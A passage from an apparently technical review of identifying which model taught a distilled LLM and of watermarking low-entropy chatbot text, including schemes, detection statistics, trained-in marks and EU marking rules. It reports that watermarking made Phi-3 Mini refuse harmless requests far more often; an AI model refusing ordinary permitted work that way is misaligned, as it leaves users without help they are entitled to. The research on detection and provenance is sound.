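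Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on the outputs of five larger models and tried to identify each student's teacher. Overall similarity between the texts was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.52. They got better results by replacing words with their parts of speech, so that "a simple guide to" becomes "determiner, adjective, noun, preposition", and training a classifier on common four-tag sequences. Its accuracy was between 51% and 71% on seven tasks, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier based on runs of one to four words did nearly as well on some tasks, and slightly better on one.

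If an earlier version of the student is available, investigators can look at what changed. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, score each candidate teacher by

f(y) = log π_student(y) − log π_earlier(y)

where y is a text by that candidate and both log-probabilities are averages per token. This is the same subtraction that Liu and colleagues used to detect machine text, applied to a different pair of models.

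The subtraction matters because some models' texts are easy for any model to predict. Suppose the student gives teacher A's texts an average log-probability of −0.9 and teacher B's −0.5, while its earlier version gave them −1.5 and −0.6. B's texts have the higher log-probability, but A's score is 0.6 and B's is only 0.1, because the later training made A's texts much more predictable to the student.

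Rawat and colleagues trained 19 small students from three teachers, and their method picked the right teacher out of four candidates every time. Likelihood without the subtraction never picked the right teacher when it was Qwen3 8B or GPT-OSS 120B. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of seven public models. It needs the student's probabilities as well as its text. It also failed completely on these public models when it had only R1's final answers without the reasoning, which is a serious limitation because many companies hide their models' reasoning.

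Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder, because it requires a cut-off for how far the top candidate must lead the next. When Rawat and colleagues chose the cut-off using students of the same teachers, the decision was right in 83% of cases. With a teacher that hadn't been used to set the cut-off, accuracy fell to 61%. When they removed the real teacher from the list, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students.

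### Whether later training erases the teacher

Released models have often been trained further after distillation. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested whether a student model still shows its teacher's grammatical patterns after that training. Their method, SCOUT, uses only the models' text. It counts patterns of three to five parts of speech and measures how similar the student is to each candidate teacher, adjusting for candidates that are similar to every model.

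SCOUT was tested on twelve public models descended from two Qwen models that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Other groups had made the twelve by training those two models further, mostly with reinforcement learning and without more of R1's answers. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve on each of four sets of prompts, and didn't identify it as the teacher of the two base models before distillation. Because the twelve share one teacher and only two parents, they are far from twelve independent tests.

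Jang and colleagues also followed thirteen other public training runs with five teachers. On mathematics prompts, each model moved closer to its teacher, relative to the other candidates, during distillation. It remained closer than before distillation at every later checkpoint, including those after preference optimization and reinforcement learning. So preference training doesn't necessarily replace the fingerprint a model got from its supervised fine-tuning data. But further supervised fine-tuning can make the original teacher impossible to identify.

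On mathematics prompts, Rawat and colleagues' method also identified R1 for all twelve descendants when it compared them with the original base model. When it compared them with the distilled parent instead, it identified R1 for only three, because R1's influence was in both models and mostly cancelled out.

### Resemblance as evidence of copying

Ko and colleagues used ATLAS to compare other models with GPT, Claude and Gemini. For six distilled models with known teachers, it attributed between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to the right family. It then attributed 94% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts to Claude, as well as 85% of Kimi K2.6's and 85% of GLM 5.2's. It attributed 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT.

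Those figures are as high as the ones for models with known teachers, but they don't establish that anyone trained on Claude's or GPT's answers. ATLAS could attribute a text to only three families, or reject it if none of the three adaptations predicted it better than the unadapted Qwen model did. It rejected 68% and 75% of the texts by Falcon3 and Granite 3.0, two models with no reported distillation from these families, and almost none of the texts by the newer models. But Falcon3 and Granite 3.0 are also older and much smaller. Chatbots may have grown more alike since then, because their developers buy similar data or because the web now contains so much chatbot text.

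A resemblance between two models' texts doesn't show which model influenced the other. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers that each left out one model, then checked which of the other models each classifier attributed the missing model's texts to. The classifier trained without Grok attributed 82.8% of Grok's texts to ChatGPT. The one trained without ChatGPT attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's texts to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model trained on large amounts of synthetic data. Phi-4 is much more likely to have learned from text like ChatGPT's than the reverse, so the Grok result alone doesn't show that Grok learned from ChatGPT.

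The main danger in attributing a single text is that its source may not be among the classifier's candidates. Suppose a classifier identifies the right family 74% of the time, as ATLAS did on new subjects and versions, but a third of the texts come from families outside its candidates. It will misattribute all of those, so only about half of its answers will be right. Modarres and colleagues warn against using attribution as the only basis for a decision about a person.

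Identifying the model behind thousands of texts is safer than identifying the model behind a single text, because random errors cancel out. But errors caused by a new model version are systematic. If a new GPT model writes more like Claude, the classifier will keep mistaking its texts for Claude's, and a larger sample will make the wrong answer look more certain.

A strong match to one candidate is therefore a reason to investigate, especially if the list included the obvious alternatives and close relatives of the suspected teacher. For example, Rawat and colleagues found that since its preview version, QwQ-32B had moved closer to DeepSeek-R1, which came out between the two releases, than to any other candidate. They call this preliminary. Jang and colleagues say that attribution needs independent evidence, and that failing to find a teacher doesn't show that a model had none. Company records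 could provide some of that evidence, for example by showing that certain accounts requested huge numbers of answers shortly before a competitor's release. A company can also watermark its model's answers in advance so that it has a known signal to test for later.

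## Watermarks in instruct models with little entropy

Watermarking biases the choice among plausible next tokens. Instruct models often have only one plausible option, so their text can carry less of the watermark signal.

### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) introduced a scheme that many later ones build on. Before the model generates each token, the program puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. The number determines a random division of the vocabulary into a green list, with a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.

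The simplest watermark never uses a red token. This damages text where only one token fits. For example, "Obama" may be on the red list after "Barack". The soft version adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token, which multiplies the odds of picking a green token by e^δ. When many tokens fit, most of the chosen ones will be green. The bias is usually too small to change the choice if the model is almost certain of a red token.

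Anyone who knows the hash function can rebuild the lists from the text alone, without the model, and count the green tokens. The test score is

z = ( G − γT ) / √( Tγ(1 − γ) )

where G is the number of green tokens and T is the total. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens a fraction γ of the time, so z will be near 0. A score above 4 occurs by chance about three times in 100,000. In one example from the paper, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, so a 36-token text should have contained about 9 green tokens. It contained 28, which has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

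The main advantage over detectors such as GPTZero is that this false positive rate can be calculated, so nobody has to measure it again for each new group of writers. But the calculation treats every token as separate evidence. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that keeps repeating the name would look watermarked, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

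### How much text the test needs

Suppose a quarter of the tokens are green and the bias is 2, which multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or 7.4. If the probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary, those odds rise from 1:3 to 7.4:3, and 71% of the tokens are green. The expected score after T tokens is (0.71 − 0.25)T / √(0.1875T), or about 1.07√T, which reaches 4 at about 15 tokens.

Now suppose one token has a probability of 97%, and a quarter of the remaining 3% is green. That token is green a quarter of the time, and the program then picks a green token 99.7% of the time. When it isn't green, the bias raises the total probability of the green tokens from 0.75% to 5.3%. On average, 29% of the tokens come out green, only slightly more than the 25% in unmarked text, so the expected score reaches 4 only after about 2,000 tokens.

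The table adds two cases in between, with the same settings.

| Probabilities at every step | Entropy | Green tokens | Tokens for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 32,000 tokens | 15.0 bits | 71% | 15 |
| Three equally likely tokens | 1.6 bits | 48% | 57 |
| One token at 90%, the rest spread over 2,000 others | 1.6 bits | 37% | 220 |
| One token at 97%, the rest spread over 2,000 others | 0.5 bits | 29% | 2,000 |

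About half of all texts of these lengths would still score below 4, since the table gives averages.

The two middle rows have the same entropy, but one needs almost four times as much text as the other. Rare tokens add a lot to the entropy but give the watermark little to work with, because the program seldom picks them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore use a different measure, which they call spike entropy:

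S = Σᵢ pᵢ / (1 + c · pᵢ)

The constant c depends on γ and δ, and is about 1.85 here. A single dominant token lowers S sharply, even if there are many rare ones. "A Watermark for Large Language Models" proves that the average share of green tokens is at least S times the share when all tokens are equally likely. For the last row, this lower bound is 27%, and the exact figure is 29%.

They tested the watermark on OPT-1.3B, a base model from Meta, by having it continue news articles for 200 tokens. Half of the vocabulary was green and the bias was again 2. The continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance. Of these texts, 98.4% scored above 4. The rest mostly had low entropy and were typically passages the model had memorized.

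A small base model writing news is close to the best case for a watermark. Yang and colleagues measured branching factors as low as 1.2 at the start of an instruct model's answers, so detecting the same watermark in a chatbot's output would probably require far more text.

### Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text

The green list changes the model's probabilities. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a scheme that preserves them on average, which Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, describe along with several others. For every token i, the program computes a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 from a secret key and the preceding few tokens. It then picks the token with the highest value of

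uᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the model's probability for the token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. The values are 0.31 and 0.41, so the program picks the second token. If the probabilities were 0.97 and 0.03, the values would be 0.49 and 0.000007, and it would pick the first. Over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires.

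Someone with the key can recompute each token's number u and add up −log(1 − u) over the text. Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Watermarked text averages more, because the watermark tends to select tokens with high numbers. If the model has four equally likely tokens at each step, the average is 2.08. If it has one token at 97% and three at 1%, the average is only 1.14, and the test needs about 56 times as much text to reach the same confidence. Detection therefore still depends on entropy, even though the watermark preserves the model's probabilities.

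The scheme also reduces diversity. Its numbers depend only on the key and the preceding tokens, so with a fixed key a model gives the same answer every time it receives the same prompt. A researcher who sampled such a chatbot 16 times with one prompt could easily mistake the identical answers for mode collapse. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, added some randomness to avoid this repetition, which gave up the exact guarantee about probabilities.

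SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, draws many candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. The watermarking key influences which token wins each match, and the overall winner becomes the next token. If one token has a probability of 97%, all the candidates in a small tournament of eight are the same token 78% of the time, so the key can't affect the choice. With four equally likely tokens, all eight candidates are the same less than once in 10,000 tournaments.

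### Adding a trained detector

Bahri and Wieting, of Google DeepMind, tested whether a detector that doesn't rely on watermarks could help where a watermark is weak. They watermarked text generated at temperature 1 by the instruct versions of Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. One of their two test sets had 5,233 prompts that asked for ideas, creative writing, summaries or answers to general questions. They estimated each prompt's entropy from four unwatermarked answers and divided the prompts by entropy into five equal groups.

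Watermark detection was about 10 percentage points less accurate on the prompts with the least entropy than on those with the most. On the fifth of prompts with the lowest entropy, adding a trained detector raised accuracy from 75% to over 95%. The detector was a version of RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, trained on unmarked answers by both models and by people. Its accuracy hardly depended on entropy.

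The next table shows how accurately the program distinguished the first 100 tokens of Gemma's answers from human answers to the same prompts, measured over all prompts. Guessing would give 50%.

| Watermark | Watermark alone | Trained detector alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, bias 0.5 | 58.0% | 85.9% | 96.2% |
| Green list, bias 2 | 80.6% | 85.1% | 96.7% |
| Green list, bias 3 | 90.2% | 82.2% | 98.2% |
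| Aaronson's scheme | 90.4% | 86.0% | 98.3% |

Bahri and Wieting conclude that the watermark and the trained detector complement each other, but the first row suggests that something else contributed too. A watermark that is right 58% of the time provides very little evidence. If both scores followed bell curves and were independent, adding the watermark should have raised the trained detector's accuracy from 85.9% to about 86.3%, but it rose to 96.2%. The most likely reason is that the combined method found a better cut-off for the detector's score. Bahri and Wieting chose the detector's own cut-off on a second set of prompts, from the same collection the detector had trained on, and it probably didn't transfer well.

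Comparing the rows in the last column shows more fairly what a watermark adds. Replacing the almost useless watermark with a good one raised accuracy from 96.2% to about 98.3%, removing more than half of the remaining errors. So the improvement on low-entropy prompts is real, but most of it probably comes from the trained detector recognizing the model's natural fingerprint.

A combined score no longer has the watermark's known false positive rate, and it may make errors on new groups of writers similar to those of other trained detectors. The detector also needs examples of the model's output, which are easy to get for the company that runs the model but may not be for anyone else.

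Bahri and Wieting watermarked two instruct models. They attribute low entropy partly to instruction tuning and RLHF, but their experiment compares prompts, not stages of training. It therefore shows that low entropy weakens a watermark, but not how much of the weakening comes from post-training. Watermarking successive checkpoints of a model such as Olmo 3, with the same prompts, would show that. The test also left out the hardest cases, which are short answers. A chatbot would normally answer "Where is Mount Whitney?" in a sentence, but the program prevented every answer from ending before 250 tokens.

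### Larger models and computer code

Models can have little entropy for reasons other than post-training. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had instruct models of many sizes rewrite texts while adding a watermark. On passages from Dickens, larger models preserved the meaning better but carried weaker watermarks. Google's Gemma 3 models could hardly carry a strong watermark at any size, because their outputs had so little entropy. This fits Ansari's random-number results for Gemma 3.

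Code was even harder to watermark, since most changes to a working program break it. Fernandez and colleagues had Llama models rewrite short Python functions with a watermark like Aaronson's, and used a detection test that allowed one false positive in 1,000. At temperature 1, the test detected the watermark in at most 3% of the working programs. Raising the temperature to 1.4 increased this to 29% for the 8-billion-parameter model, but only 71% of its programs worked. At that temperature, 90% of the 70-billion-parameter model's programs worked, but the test detected the watermark in practically none of them.

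The functions averaged only 80 to 180 tokens, depending on the collection, so longer programs should be easier to detect. Rewriting also leaves a model less freedom than writing from scratch. But raising the temperature until the watermark becomes detectable isn't a good solution for code. Ignoring low-entropy tokens when testing for the watermark didn't help much. On the Dickens passages, it improved detection in a minority of configurations, and never by more than 20%.

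### What theory allows

In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) studied a stricter kind of watermark. Without the key, nobody should be able to detect it, even with many answers and any feasible amount of computation. It should also survive changes to many of the tokens.

Schemes of this kind use a pseudorandom code, a string of bits that looks random but that the key holder can still recognize after many bits have changed. When several tokens are plausible, the next bit of the code influences which one is chosen. When only one is plausible, that token may not match the bit, and the mismatch counts as one more error, so low entropy has much the same effect as damage to the text.

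Earlier schemes that were both undetectable and robust needed many high-entropy tokens, and the entropy required grew with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. An older undetectable scheme needed much less entropy, but it worked only if a large block of the text stayed unchanged. Mazor and colleagues proved that, regardless of vocabulary size, a watermark can be undetectable and survive the random replacement of almost half the tokens, even if only a fixed fraction of the tokens have a single bit of entropy. The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption and covers random changes, not ones chosen to defeat the watermark.

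An instruct model can meet this condition. A branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to an average of 0.26 bits per token. A model with two equally likely tokens at every fourth step and only one possible token at the others has about the same average, and the theorem applies to it. Post-training therefore doesn't rule out a robust watermark in principle. But the theorem only covers sufficiently long passages, so it doesn't guarantee a robust watermark for short answers.

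### Effects on refusals and facts

The obvious remedy for text with little entropy is a stronger watermark, but that interferes more with what the model would have written. Verma and colleagues tested how the green list and Aaronson's scheme affect the behaviour of seven instruct models. In the four models they studied most closely, both watermarks lowered truthfulness scores on TruthfulQA, and the green list lowered them more.

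Watermarking affected refusals differently in different models. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refused harmless requests, such as questions about how to kill a Python process, far more often. These refusals rose by 14.2% under the green list and 43.5% under Aaronson's scheme. Qwen2 7B refused fewer harmless requests but gave unsafe answers slightly more often. Verma and colleagues conclude that a watermark can disturb the behavior a model learned in alignment training, even when the text still reads well.

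The 43.5% is surprising, because Aaronson's scheme preserves the model's probabilities on average over keys and so shouldn't change how often a model refuses. The chat template may explain this. It puts the same tokens before every answer, so under a single key the first word of every answer gets the same random numbers. A key that favours "I'm" or "Sorry" would increase refusals on all prompts, and another key might reduce them. If so, the shift is due more to the key than to the scheme, and a company could avoid it by including the user's prompt in the hash.

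Verma and colleagues generated two to four watermarked answers and let a reward model choose the best one. This largely restored the original behaviour without making the watermark harder to detect.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, measured the effect on factual accuracy more directly. For each question, they gave instruct models a paragraph containing the answer, and they compared 1,000 answers with and without a watermark. They adjusted each watermark's strength until the test detected a set share of the watermarked answers at a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama 3.1 8B lost.

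| Watermark | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| Gumbel-Max (similar to Aaronson's) | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The results for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B were similar. The green list did the most damage to numbers and dates. The watermark can push the model from "May 12" to "May 21", or it can cause the error by changing an earlier word. If the model writes "session" instead of "meeting", it may then pay less attention to the part of the paragraph that gives the date. Turning off the watermark for names, numbers and other factual tokens reduced the green list's loss from 12.9 to 2.4 points at the same detection rate. Increasing the model's attention to the relevant facts as well reduced the loss to 0.9 points.

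These answers had very little entropy. Their perplexity was 1.45 without a watermark and 12.98 with a green list strong enough for 90% detection, so the watermark distorted them heavily. Its effect on an essay would probably be much smaller. The smaller losses under the other two schemes are harder to explain, because these schemes preserve the model's probabilities on average. Aaronson's scheme has no bias to adjust, and one way to strengthen it is to raise the temperature, which can cause mistakes even without a watermark.

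### Marks trained into a model

All of these schemes work in the program that picks tokens, so the watermark disappears if someone runs the model's weights with another program. A watermark trained into the weights would remain unless later training erased it.

Wu and Cao (2026) proposed such a mark in *SLIM* for people who want to know whether a company trained a model on their writing. The owner splits a text after about the first fifth and has a language model produce many paraphrases of the opening, each with a different continuation. A model trained on all of these becomes unusually erratic at the point where the text was split. To test a model, the owner asks it to continue the opening 60 times and compares the first three words of the continuations. The owner then repeats the test with an opening three words shorter, where the model should behave normally.

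The next table shows how far the test statistic for three watermarked texts moved from its value for the original model. More negative numbers mean a stronger watermark, and values below −40 count as detection.

| Marked text | Before further training | After RLHF | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −141 | −135 | −128 | −52 |
| Second | −153 | −158 | −65 | −48 |
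| Third | −90 | −103 | −51 | −46 |

RLHF hardly changed the mark, while further training on ordinary text weakened it considerably. RLHF might have been expected to remove the mark by narrowing the model's outputs, since the mark consists of unusually varied continuations. However, the marked texts were scientific abstracts and the preference data, from UltraFeedback, consisted of chat answers, so the results may only mean that preference training on chats doesn't affect a model's memory of unrelated abstracts. The sample was also only three texts, and longer RLHF could have a larger effect.

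SLIM shows that a model learned from certain data, but it doesn't watermark the text the model writes. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) trained a watermark for generated text into mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small networks, or "experts". They trained three secretly chosen experts to favour a fixed green list of tokens. To test a text, the owner runs it through a copy of the marked model to find where those experts were active, then checks whether the tokens that follow are green more often than the unmarked model would predict.

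At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected 92.5% of watermarked 300-token texts on average across eight models. At 100 tokens, it detected only about half. The watermark lowered average benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, but accuracy on HumanEval's programming problems fell by 1.8 points.

The watermark also survived distillation, much as a teacher model's style does. te Lintelo and colleagues had two of the marked models continue 40,000 passages of web text, then trained a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, on each model's output. The test detected 79% and 81% of the two students' texts, compared with just over 1% of texts from students trained on unmarked models' output. When they trained the marked models on ordinary web text for another 1,000 steps, detection fell to between 60% and 66%. They didn't test RLHF, so it isn't known whether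 this watermark would survive preference training as well as SLIM's did.

A student model can pick up a watermark from its training text, even if the watermark isn't in the teacher's weights. Fernandez and colleagues describe earlier work in which models trained on watermarked text showed detectable traces of the watermark, a property known as radioactivity. A company that watermarks its chatbot's answers may therefore be able to tell that a competitor trained on them, and these traces would be stronger evidence than a similar style.

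### The European duty to mark text

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. Models launched after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus", gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, so as of December 2026 the duty applies to old and new systems.

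Anthropic has signed the code of practice for Article 50(2), as Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. The "all" in that headline is too broad. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises marking from the first day for models launched in the EU on or after 2 August. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that the company marks the output of these models wherever it offers them. In October, OpenAI announced a narrower plan that covers text and code generated in the EU, according to Bonk (2026) in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. OpenAI found in its own tests that editing or paraphrasing can weaken text watermarks, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

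A positive result doesn't mean a machine had the ideas. Axios points out that a press officer who only asks Claude to tidy up or translate a press release could end up with a watermarked document. A negative result is even less informative because, as Android Authority reports, Anthropic's key can show only how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text and can't rule out another company's model. Ball also notes that most people have no access to the detectors.

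Short factual answers are the hardest to watermark, and this is true of any scheme that preserves the model's probabilities. In the earlier example, a model always answers "Paris" but has 50 equally likely ways of phrasing it. If the test wrongly flags any given text for only 3 keys in 100,000, the chance that it flags any of the 50 phrasings, and so detects the watermark, is at most 50 times that, or 0.15%. Allowing a false positive rate of 1% raises the limit to 50%. Reliable detection at the stricter rate would require about 33,000 equally likely answers, or 15 bits of entropy. At 0.26 bits per token, that takes nearly 60 tokens even with a perfect scheme.

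A green list can exceed this limit because it changes the model's probabilities, but this may change the fact in a factual answer. Anthropic instead reduces its watermark in factual passages, according to Android Authority, and acknowledges that detection works poorly on small samples. If a teacher thinks a student and a chatbot are equally likely to have written a one-sentence answer, and the test could have detected the chatbot's watermark only 0.15% of the time, finding no watermark lowers the probability that the chatbot wrote it from 50% to 49.96%. Testing many answers from the same source together would provide more evidence, as te Lintelo and colleagues suggest for their own watermark.
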